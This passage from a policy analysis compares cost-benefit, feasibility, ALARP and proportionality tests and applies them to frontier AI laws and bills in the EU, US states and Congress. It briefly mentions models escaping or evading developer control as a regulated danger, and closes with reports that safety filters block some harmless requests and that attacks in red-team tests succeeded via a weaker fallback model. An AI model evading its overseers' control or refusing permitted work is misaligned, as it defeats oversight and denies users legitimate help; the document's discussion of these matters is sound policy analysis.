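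In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Court went further and required an agency to consider cost. Congress had told the EPA to regulate toxic emissions such as mercury from power plants if it found this "appropriate and necessary". The EPA made that finding without considering cost, which it planned to address later when it set the limits. It estimated the cost at $9.6 billion a year and the benefits it could price from cutting the toxic pollutants at only $4 million to $6 million. The same equipment would also remove fine particles, which raised the estimated benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion. By five votes to four, the Court held that the EPA could not reasonably read "appropriate" to exclude cost. It did not require a formal analysis in dollars or decide whether the EPA could count the particle benefits.

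Both rulings depended on whether the agency's reading of the law was reasonable. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear law means. An AI regulator whose statute says only that safeguards must be "appropriate" should therefore expect to have to consider cost, and should not count on judges accepting its view of how to do so.

### Could this review stop a frontier AI rule?

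OIRA rarely blocks a rule outright. According to Susan Dudley, who ran the office from 2007 to 2009, agencies withdraw about 6% of rules during review, and OIRA sends back fewer than 1%. It is more likely to weaken a rule, and whether it does depends on politics and the quality of the analysis. If the president wants a strict AI rule, OIRA's economists are unlikely to stop it.

Many cost-benefit analyses are only a few pages long, and agencies often write them after choosing the rule. These give OIRA little to challenge. Narrow technical rules with detailed figures are the most vulnerable to pressure from OIRA, because a reviewer can point to a number and ask for a looser limit. A requirement for a particular security measure with a known price would probably face more of this pressure than a general duty to manage catastrophic risk. Careful analysis by an agency can therefore make its rule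 easier to weaken.

Courts are a more serious obstacle. About 30% of challenged rules fail there, and by one count the figure was around 90% for the first Trump administration. Most challenges concern procedure or legal authority rather than the cost-benefit analysis. When judges do examine the economics, they mainly want the agency to explain each choice it made.

Financial crises are the closest precedent for AI catastrophes, because they are also rare, extremely costly and hard to predict. One court upheld a rule that required financial firms to report data, although the regulator had described the benefits only in words. Sunstein has suggested that even a rule costing $600 million could survive without figures for its benefits if it helped prevent a financial crisis. An AI regulator that explained why it could not estimate the probability of a catastrophe would have a similar defence.

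Some judges have been stricter. In 2011 a federal appeals court struck down a securities rule on how shareholders nominate company directors because of flaws in its cost-benefit analysis. Another court had earlier struck down the asbestos ban for similar reasons. Most scholars condemned both decisions, but Masur and Posner (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Judicial Role*, defend them and expect courts to examine these analyses more closely.

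A cap on costs could be a bigger hurdle for AI safety rules than either test. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to identify ten rules for repeal for every new one, and to keep the total cost of that year's new rules below zero. The benefits of a new rule do not count towards this cap. The order exempts national security rules, so an AI safeguard's chances might depend more on whether the White House classified it as a security measure than on how many lives it was estimated to save.

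Industry-friendly groups also want agencies to count more costs. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) has asked the White House to make agencies estimate how each AI rule affects new companies, competition and American competitiveness. Those effects are real, but forecasts of them would be nearly as speculative as forecasts of a catastrophe.

### Gross disproportion in Britain

The British version of the test comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when part of an underground road collapsed. The court had to decide whether the Board could reasonably have made the roof and sides secure. The Court of Appeal ruled that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and may leave a measure out only by showing that the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. One judge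 added that cost should count for less as the risk grows.

HSE applies the ruling to every duty to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Its inspectors usually compare what a company does with established good practice, without calculating costs and benefits. A company cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to justify departing from good practice unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective. The calculation is for cases where no good practice exists, or where it is out of date or does not fit.

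In those cases the company divides the cost of a measure by its benefit. If the result is higher than the disproportion factor, the company does not have to adopt the measure. No court has fixed this factor, and HSE has no formula for it. HSE's nuclear inspectors start from figures that the regulator gave to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The checklist says that a factor above 10 is unlikely, so the owner of the chemical plant might have to spend up to about £93,000 for a safety benefit worth £9,283. A presentation to the pipeline operators' association, UKOPA (2006), said the factor is "rarely" above about 30.

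HSE also has rules about which costs count:

- The company's ability to pay is irrelevant, because HSE wants the same standard for everyone. A feasibility test does the opposite.
- Savings reduce the cost. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of major hazards, gives lower plant replacement costs as an example.
- Only the company's own costs count, and not those that fall on other people.

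Under ALARP, if a safeguard makes a model useless to a vaccine researcher, the developer could count its own lost sales but not the researcher's lost work. ALARP therefore leaves out lost capability much as the feasibility test does, although a full cost-benefit analysis would include it.

HSE also compares each option with the present situation and expects the company to choose the safest one whose cost is not grossly disproportionate. With the midpoint estimates for chromium and a disproportion factor of 3 for workers, that would mean a limit of 0.25 micrograms, a twentieth of the limit OSHA set. Employers would still have to be able to meet it, and OSHA doubted they could meet even a limit of 1 microgram.

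Some people in Britain think the test demands too much. A government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton concluded in the UK Government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) that nuclear operators and inspectors apply ALARP too cautiously, seeking further local reductions in risk while often neglecting cost, delay and wider national priorities. The taskforce's remedy, quoted in Nail's *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (2025), is to drop gross disproportion and require what is "proportionate". Nail's law firm had proposed nearly the same wording. A 2011 UK Supreme Court judgment had already called the gross-disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the law.

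The government has accepted all of the taskforce's recommendations and aims to finish the reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports a think tank's finding that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had made significant progress, and that some clarifications of how the law defines risk were more than 90 days late.

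### ALARP in AI safety cases

While Britain considers weakening the test, some researchers want to apply it to frontier AI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear operators have written them since the 1960s, and some AI developers have begun to use them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) propose that AI safety cases follow the procedure used in older industries. The developer first tries to eliminate a hazard, then reduces whatever it cannot eliminate, and records the risk that remains. It may stop when the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

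One example is a model that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The developer cannot remove all the relevant knowledge from the training data, because there is too much of it. So it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and adds another safeguard because that training is imperfect. Someone at the company then takes responsibility for the remaining risk.

ALARP can be applied to a catastrophe only after somebody has chosen a finite value for the harm, and the result then depends on that choice. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model has even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They suggest that ALARP eases this difficulty because it lets a developer stop when more safety would cost far too much. But the disproportion ratio is C ÷ ((p₀ − p₁) × H). If the harm H is infinite, the ratio is zero for every safeguard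 that helps at all, whatever it costs, so ALARP never lets the developer stop.

Uncertainty causes a similar problem. HSE's checklist notes that some inputs may be wrong by a factor of three or more, so a cost only slightly over the limit is not a convincing reason to leave out a measure. With AI, reasonable estimates of a catastrophe's probability could easily differ by a factor of 1,000. If a developer used a middle estimate that could be 1,000 times too low, and the disproportion factor was 10, a safeguard would have to cost 10,000 times its estimated benefit to show gross disproportion. That would make ALARP very strict. However, HSE does not expect companies to deal with hazards that are not "reasonably foreseeable", and a developer could argue that the catastrophe falls into this category. If that argument succeeded, the test would require almost nothing.

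Even a strict ALARP rule can leave too much risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that there may be no practicable way to reduce a new technology's risk to an acceptable level. Britain's nuclear regulator therefore sets an upper limit, treating a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable, whatever reducing it would cost. It also sets a lower limit of 1 in a million a year, below which a risk is "broadly acceptable". Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, would like similar limits for AI, but they think risk estimates are still too unreliable to be the basis for deciding whether a model may be released. For now, they want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds and to use risk estimates to help set them.

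Good practice is probably the part of ALARP that would transfer best to AI, because inspectors can enforce it without estimating probabilities. A regulator could require developers to match the strongest safeguards that any of them has shown to work, or to prove that their own are equally effective. The required safeguards would need regular updating, and HSE warns that even a universal practice in an industry may not be good enough.

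### Arguments for and against the test

The best argument for cost-benefit analysis is that safety money spent in one place is not available elsewhere. Suppose two rules each cost $100 million, and one prevents 2 deaths while the other prevents 50. A feasibility test might require both or neither, depending on the finances of the two industries. A regulator who compares the rules can see that spending the money on the second instead of the first would save 48 more people. Cost-benefit analysis does not always favour weaker rules. The UK Government's *Managing risks to the public* argues that using the same values for preventing deaths across departments would increase protection in some areas and curb it in others.

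The cost-benefit test makes officials write down their assumptions, so other people can challenge them. OSHA's estimates of the benefits of its chromium rule, for example, covered such wide ranges that anyone could see how little the agency knew about those benefits.

The most serious objection is that effects that nobody can price tend to drop out of the total. The fish in *Entergy* are one example. In *Michigan v. EPA*, the $4 million to $6 million covered only one effect of mercury, the lower IQ of some children whose families eat fish they catch themselves. Ziosi and colleagues say that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to AI because many of the expected harms, such as discrimination or a loss of public trust, are hard to quantify.

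Estimating even the harms that analysts can count requires many judgements. Driesen cites a National Academy of Sciences finding that analysts must choose an assumption at fifty points in a risk assessment because the data run out. Driesen's complaint about distribution also applies, because the total does not show who pays and who is hurt.

Analysis also takes time. The EPA spent ten years on its asbestos ban before the court overturned it. An AI regulator that took even two years would be analysing models that developers had already replaced.

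### Catastrophes without a record

Engineers can estimate the chance of an explosion at a chemical plant from the failure rates of valves and pipes and from accidents at similar plants. Ziosi and colleagues note that no such record exists for a loss of human control over AI. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that analysts cannot even list all the events whose probabilities they would need, because no one has thought of some of the possible harms. It proposes constructing imagined disasters systematically, which would reduce the number of unforeseen harms but could not supply reliable probabilities.

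When the risk reduction from a measure is hard to estimate, an analyst can calculate how large it would have to be for the measure to pay for itself. This break-even risk reduction is C ÷ H. A measure that costs $100 million and guards against a $10 billion disaster breaks even if it lowers the probability of the disaster by one percentage point. People may agree that a safeguard reduces the risk by more or less than that without agreeing on the exact figure. The method is less useful when the break-even point falls in the middle of the range that experts dispute.

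The economist Martin Weitzman raised a deeper difficulty with cost-benefit tests in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Scientists have limited data on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, so they cannot rule out extreme warming. The result of the test then depends on how fast the probability of a disaster falls as its size increases.

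Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing $10 billion, and each tenfold larger loss is ten times less likely. The $10 billion disaster adds $1 billion to the expected loss. The $100 billion disaster has a 1 in 100 chance and also adds $1 billion, as does the $1 trillion disaster. The total keeps growing as the analyst adds larger disasters. If each tenfold larger loss were a hundred times less likely, the amounts would be $1 billion, $100 million, $10 million and so on, and the total would never exceed about $1.1 billion. Statisticians call the first pattern a fat tail and the second a thinner one.

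Weitzman combined a fat tail with the standard assumption that each lost dollar hurts more as people get poorer, and hurts without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Together, these assumptions make the expected loss infinite, which implies that society should pay almost anything to reduce the risk. Weitzman did not take this literally. The model needs some cap on how bad a catastrophe can be, and he argued that the result depends heavily on that cap, about which economists know very little. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis obscures this dependence by concentrating on the likely outcomes.

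William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. If people placed unlimited value on survival, they would spend nearly everything they had on preventing asteroid strikes and every other unlikely way the world might end, and they do not. Robert Pindyck showed in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that if the harm from a catastrophe has an upper limit, a fat tail does not necessarily justify spending more than a thin one. He also noted that climate change competes for money with other possible catastrophes, such as pandemics and nuclear terrorism.

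The critics are right that an infinite expected loss gives a regulator no guidance, because it would justify every safeguard against every imaginable disaster, including safeguards that conflict with each other. But an analysis still has to include unlikely catastrophes. If an AI catastrophe is possible at all, it could account for most of the expected harm, and a study that counted only fraud and faulty advice would miss it. The analyst still has to choose a cap on the loss and a probability of catastrophe, and for AI both choices are largely guesses.

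### Waiting for better evidence

ICLE argues that if the numbers are this poor, a regulator might reasonably wait until they improve. A rule that turns out to be wrong is hard to undo, and waiting keeps open the option of writing a better one later. Its main example is commercial spaceflight. In 2004 Congress barred the aviation regulator from setting safety standards for the people on board until enough flights had taken place, unless a serious accident happened first. Companies still needed licences and had to warn passengers of the dangers. ICLE credits this approach with helping to create the American commercial space industry.

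The comparison with spaceflight works better for ordinary AI products than for catastrophes. Space passengers had agreed to the risk in writing, and the regulator kept its powers to protect everyone else, whereas the people an AI catastrophe would harm have not agreed to the risk. Waiting for a serious accident before regulating is tolerable when an accident would kill a few volunteers, but the first serious accident with a very capable AI system might be a catastrophe. A catastrophe is also harder to undo than a bad rule, so the value of keeping options open is a reason for caution about taking the risk as well as about making the rule.

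Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that requiring strong evidence before regulating is not neutral. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers study what is easy to measure, so the evidence tends to understate some harms. A long run without accidents can also mislead, as when the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation for years.

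That history shows that a high standard of proof benefits companies that withhold evidence. If a regulator may act only after showing that benefits exceed costs, a company can make a rule harder to justify by withholding its test results. This does not mean that people who want more evidence about AI are acting in bad faith, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating them as a single camp.

Casper and colleagues therefore want the first rules to produce evidence, for example by making developers document their systems and report what goes wrong. Such rules cost much less than most safeguards, so they can pass a cost-benefit test even if the probability of a catastrophe is very low. ICLE also wants regulators to monitor how developers test their systems and which failures occur, preferably under existing laws. The two sides disagree much more about expensive safeguards, where a regulator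 who waits for good estimates accepts the risk in the meantime.

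## Which test AI laws and bills use

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes closest of any AI statute to including a feasibility test. It sorts AI systems mainly by use. It bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring, however profitable they are. For "high-risk" uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking, it requires developers to manage the dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights.

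### The EU's high-risk rules

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. Any remaining risk must be acceptable.

Article 9 includes only half of OSHA's test, because it leaves out whether the industry can afford the control. Read literally, it would require a company that sells CV-screening software to include a workable safeguard even if the expense wiped out its profits.

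Other clauses soften this. Article 9 covers only risks that developers can "reasonably" reduce through design or information for users, and a court could interpret that word to include cost. Article 8 refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so developers probably don't have to invent new safeguards. Although the EU wording has no affordability limit, it may therefore force less new technology than OSHA's test can.

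For most high-risk uses, developers check their own compliance before they sell the system. They must document the risks and make the first judgement about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. National authorities can inspect afterwards. European standards bodies are writing technical standards that should define "acceptable" more precisely, and developers who follow them will be presumed to comply with the law.

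Those standards are late, and the European Commission gave this as its main reason for proposing to delay the high-risk duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the duties to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Article 9 therefore does not bind anyone yet.

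### General-purpose models and proportionality

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaches in August 2026. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must "assess and mitigate" the risks, test the models, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The Act does not specify how far they have to reduce the risks.

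The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, partly fills that gap. Developers who sign it decide in advance how much of each risk they would accept, usually by describing capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. They add a safety margin, and may go ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable by those criteria. This is formally a risk-only test because cost is not one of the criteria, but developers write the criteria themselves, so cost can influence them without being mentioned. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused and has to show in its own way that it complies with the Act.

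Cost is a more explicit consideration under proportionality, a general principle of EU law. In *Fedesa* (1990), a case about hormones in livestock, the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities must choose the least onerous of the suitable measures, and that the burden must not be disproportionate to the aim. The AI Act similarly requires the Code's measures against systemic risks to be proportionate to the severity and probability of those risks.

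Suppose the Commission wanted a developer to run a long laboratory trial to find out whether its model helps novices with virology. Proportionality raises three questions:

- Would the trial show anything useful about the danger? Anthropic's own trial did not settle the question.
- Would a cheaper test answer the question equally well?
- Is the burden excessive for the danger at stake? It probably is if the model knows little biology.

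The Code lets signatories do less testing and skip outside evaluators when a new model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has been through a full assessment.

Proportionality resembles Britain's gross-disproportion test, since both weigh the burden of a safety measure against a danger without needing a monetary value for each. But ALARP puts the burden of proof on the company, while proportionality mainly limits public authorities, so the Commission would have to defend its demand. In the Code, proportionality affects how much testing and paperwork a developer does more than how safe the model has to be.

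### State laws that require a plan

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI. The three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. None of the laws sets a level of safety that a model has to reach.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must explain how they decide that a model is dangerous and what they do about it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

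A developer can therefore break the law by ignoring its own plan, but not by writing a weak one. It can give cost as much weight as it likes when it writes the plan, and it can loosen the plan later if it publishes its reasons. To win a penalty, the state must prove that the developer broke its promises or misled people, but need not prove anything about the danger. The law is a disclosure rule that also requires the developer to keep its promises, and none of the four tests describes it.

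The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with wording close to California's, and the new text left out the ban. The law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315.

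### "Reasonable care" in California's vetoed bill

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take "reasonable care" to keep them from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm. It would also have banned the release of models that posed such a risk, required outside audits and created a state oversight board. An earlier draft required "reasonable assurance" of safety, but legislators softened the phrase after industry objected.

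In American law, reasonable care is close to a cost-benefit test. The best-known statement comes from Judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while nobody was on board. Hand wrote that an owner is careless to skip a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) times the resulting loss (L), or B < PL. If a $100,000 safeguard would eliminate a 1 in 100 chance of a $50 million loss, leaving it out is careless, because the expected loss is $500,000.

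Juries rarely do this arithmetic, and they also consider what other companies do, but following common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for not supplying radios that would have warned of a storm, although few owners did so at the time. So under SB 1047 a court could have found a whole industry careless, but the state would have had to prove it, usually after the harm had happened.

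Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered models because they were large and expensive, regardless of how people used them. He also warned that it could curtail innovation. SB 53, enacted a year later, did not include the duty of care.

### The FRONTIER Act

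Federal legislators have been more willing to consider a test. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, negotiated a long discussion draft and released it in June 2026. The part on frontier AI became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

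The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. These are developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. The verifier judges whether the developer's safeguards reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the probability and size of each.

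The FRONTIER definition resembles a cost-benefit test, but it weighs the whole model rather than each safeguard. Suppose a hypothetical model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. Now suppose a $100 million safeguard would halve the chance of the disaster. It would save $5 billion in expected losses, fifty times its cost. A cost-benefit test would require the safeguard, and so would reasonable care under Hand's formula. The FRONTIER definition would not, because the model already passes without it. This is the same mistake as judging the press guard and the sensor as a package.

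The FRONTIER definition is stricter for a model with modest benefits. A model with $1 billion in benefits would fail if its expected loss was still $5 billion after every sensible safeguard. A feasibility test might allow it if it had the best available protection.

The definition does not include a safeguard's cost to the developer. Lost capability counts indirectly, though, because a less useful model has smaller benefits. The vaccine researcher's loss would therefore matter, as it would in a full cost-benefit analysis.

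The verifiers choose the benchmarks and methods, and an Under Secretary of Commerce approves them when granting a licence. Each verifier reports at least every six months and recommends corrections. Fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation apply to breaches of duties such as giving the verifier access and responding to its reports. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions no separate fine for falling short of the benefit-risk standard. A developer could apparently receive a bad report, explain what it intended to do, publish a summary and continue, unless the danger was imminent.

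The July bill is looser for smaller companies. Policy Gradients, a newsletter that supports the bill, notes that developers in the tier below need only an audit of whether they follow their own framework. For them, the bill resembles SB 53 with an auditor added. The bill covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and the Under Secretary can raise that threshold but not lower it, so it could miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently.

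The bill would also give the Secretary of Commerce a separate emergency power to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks without human oversight or escape from the developer's control. The Secretary would not have to weigh the cost of the order, so this is a risk-only test.

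A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

Trahan has since released a revised version without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as the least prescriptive of the three main bills in Congress, with no binding federal safety standards. It still relies on independent verifiers but no longer overrides stronger state laws.

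### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Such a licensing rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, so inconclusive evidence, like that from Anthropic's biology tests, could keep a model off the market. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, the same evidence would probably leave the model on the market, because the Secretary has to justify an emergency order.

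Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In June 2026 the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI describes the result as a de facto licensing scheme and wants to replace it with a clearly defined procedure for restricting models.

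Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026 and, according to Targeted News Service, the draft text on 2 December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promises civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

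Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of this would start after 18 months, but the emergency power would begin almost at once.

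The Commerce Department would probably consider cost when writing the standards that determine the test developers actually face, even though "unacceptably dangerous" sounds like a risk-only test. Executive Order 12866 and *Michigan v. EPA* both favor considering cost unless the statute forbids it, and Congress would need wording like the Clean Air Act's to do that.

### The Senate's duty of care

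Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar are negotiating their own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised Reuters' reporting on the talks in September, before any text was public. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge a block in federal court.

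If the final wording requires *reasonable* care, courts will probably read it much as they would have read SB 1047 and take cost into account. "With the goal of preventing" is vaguer, because a developer could have that goal and still do too little. A judge would need some other standard for how much effort is enough.

### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

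The thresholds are much the same as in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, but the procedure differs. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for the order, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue an order first and defend it afterwards.

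The court would also have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This objection is only partly right, because the court would weigh the harms of a block only after finding an imminent risk of mass casualties. But the draft gives no guidance on how to compare, say, a 5% chance of 10,000 deaths with a certain loss of billions of dollars in business. A judge who followed the text closely might give the business loss more attention.

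The thresholds in these texts also do not include a probability. A 1 in 10 chance of a $1 billion loss is an expected loss of $100 million, and a 1 in 10,000 chance is an expected loss of $100,000. Words such as "material" and "foreseeable" could cover either. In the Benzene case, the Supreme Court gave OSHA a rough idea of which odds were significant, but an AI regulator would have to choose its own figure, and developers would challenge it in court.

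The table sets the wording of each law, code and bill beside the test it most resembles.

| Law, code or bill | Status in December 2026 | Key wording or rule | Who sets the level of safety | Who has to prove what | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Reduce risk "in as far as technically feasible" | Developer, guided by EU standards | Developer documents that the remaining risk is acceptable | Feasibility, with no affordability limit |
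| EU general-purpose model duties and Code | In force; the Code is voluntary | "Assess and mitigate"; go ahead only if risk is acceptable | Developer, under Commission supervision | Developer justifies its decision; Commission justifies extra demands | Risk-only at the developer's chosen level, plus proportionality |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Enacted; RAISE starts in January 2027 | Publish a safety plan and report incidents | Developer | State proves a violation | None (disclosure) |
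| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | "Reasonable care" | Courts | State proves carelessness | Cost-benefit |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced; Trahan has since revised it | Benefits "outweigh" catastrophic risk | Licensed verifiers | Verifier judges the safeguards; Secretary justifies an emergency order | Benefit against risk for the whole model; risk-only in emergencies |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Approval before release | Government | Developer obtains approval | Depends on the approval criteria |
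| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government safety standards | Commerce Department | Developer meets the standards | Risk-only in tone; cost likely to enter through rulemaking |
| Senate negotiators' plan | Under negotiation | Duty of care | Undecided | Company can challenge a block in court | Probably cost-benefit |
| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced | Imminent risk above fixed thresholds | Federal court | Commerce Department proves the risk | Risk threshold, then the cost of blocking |

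### The dispute over federal rules

ARI argued in August that no law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. The July FRONTIER Act has verifiers judge whether safeguards are adequate, but judging adequacy is different from requiring it, and on that reading ARI was right.

In September, ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" government-set standards, independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They did not specify how strict the standards should be or whether cost should count. Either a cost-benefit rule or a risk-only rule could satisfy their request, so the coalition may find it harder to stay united once Congress has to choose.

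ARI also wants the government to do the checking at first, because a market of independent evaluators does not yet exist. The SAFE AI Act is closer to this approach than the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts. Anthropic's draft is furthest from it, since evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicts in Hashim's article that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

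Anthropic defends its draft as "sensible policies". After the criticism, its head of federal affairs said that the section on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would revise it. Hashim thinks the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall, but that it has better provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

Obernolte has argued that Congress must keep up with AI "without undermining American innovation". His office presents the spending thresholds as a way to spare smaller companies red tape, which is a sensible answer to the problem of fixed costs. The White House was more sceptical in its March 2026 policy framework, where it opposed any new federal body to write AI rules and preferred existing agencies and industry-led standards, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. By June, according to ARI, the administration was restricting models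 itself.

The other main complaint is that every state might write different rules. According to LawAI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws before Trahan agreed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and that a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July bill would still have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits, transparency and incident reports for catastrophic risk.

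The laws that states have passed so far require similar things, which weakens this worry. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. A developer can largely meet all three state laws with one well-written plan. The worry would be much stronger if one state adopted a feasibility test and another a cost-benefit test, because a developer might then have to build to the strictest standard everywhere or offer different models in different states. None of the three main bills now in Congress would prevent that, since they all leave stronger state laws in place.

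## What AI safety measures cost, and how each test judges them

A regulator enforcing any of these bills would need to know what safeguards cost and, under most of the tests, how much risk they remove. Developers and researchers have begun to publish cost figures, but risk figures are scarcer and depend heavily on assumptions.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic sells its most capable model in two versions, which makes some of the cost of safeguards visible. Claude Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos is the same model with fewer safeguards, and only approved organisations can use it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the same price for both of the latest versions, so test scores are more informative than price about what the safeguards cost.

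The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that the gap for the 5.1 versions, released in September 2026, was 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer work done through typed commands. The cybersecurity safeguards interfered even though the tasks did not involve hacking. This is partly deliberate, because Anthropic sets its filters to block some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through, according to its *System Card* (2026) for those versions.

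When the filters block a request, a weaker model usually answers instead. paddo points out that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 happened while the weaker model was answering. This is a loss of safety that a performance test does not measure.

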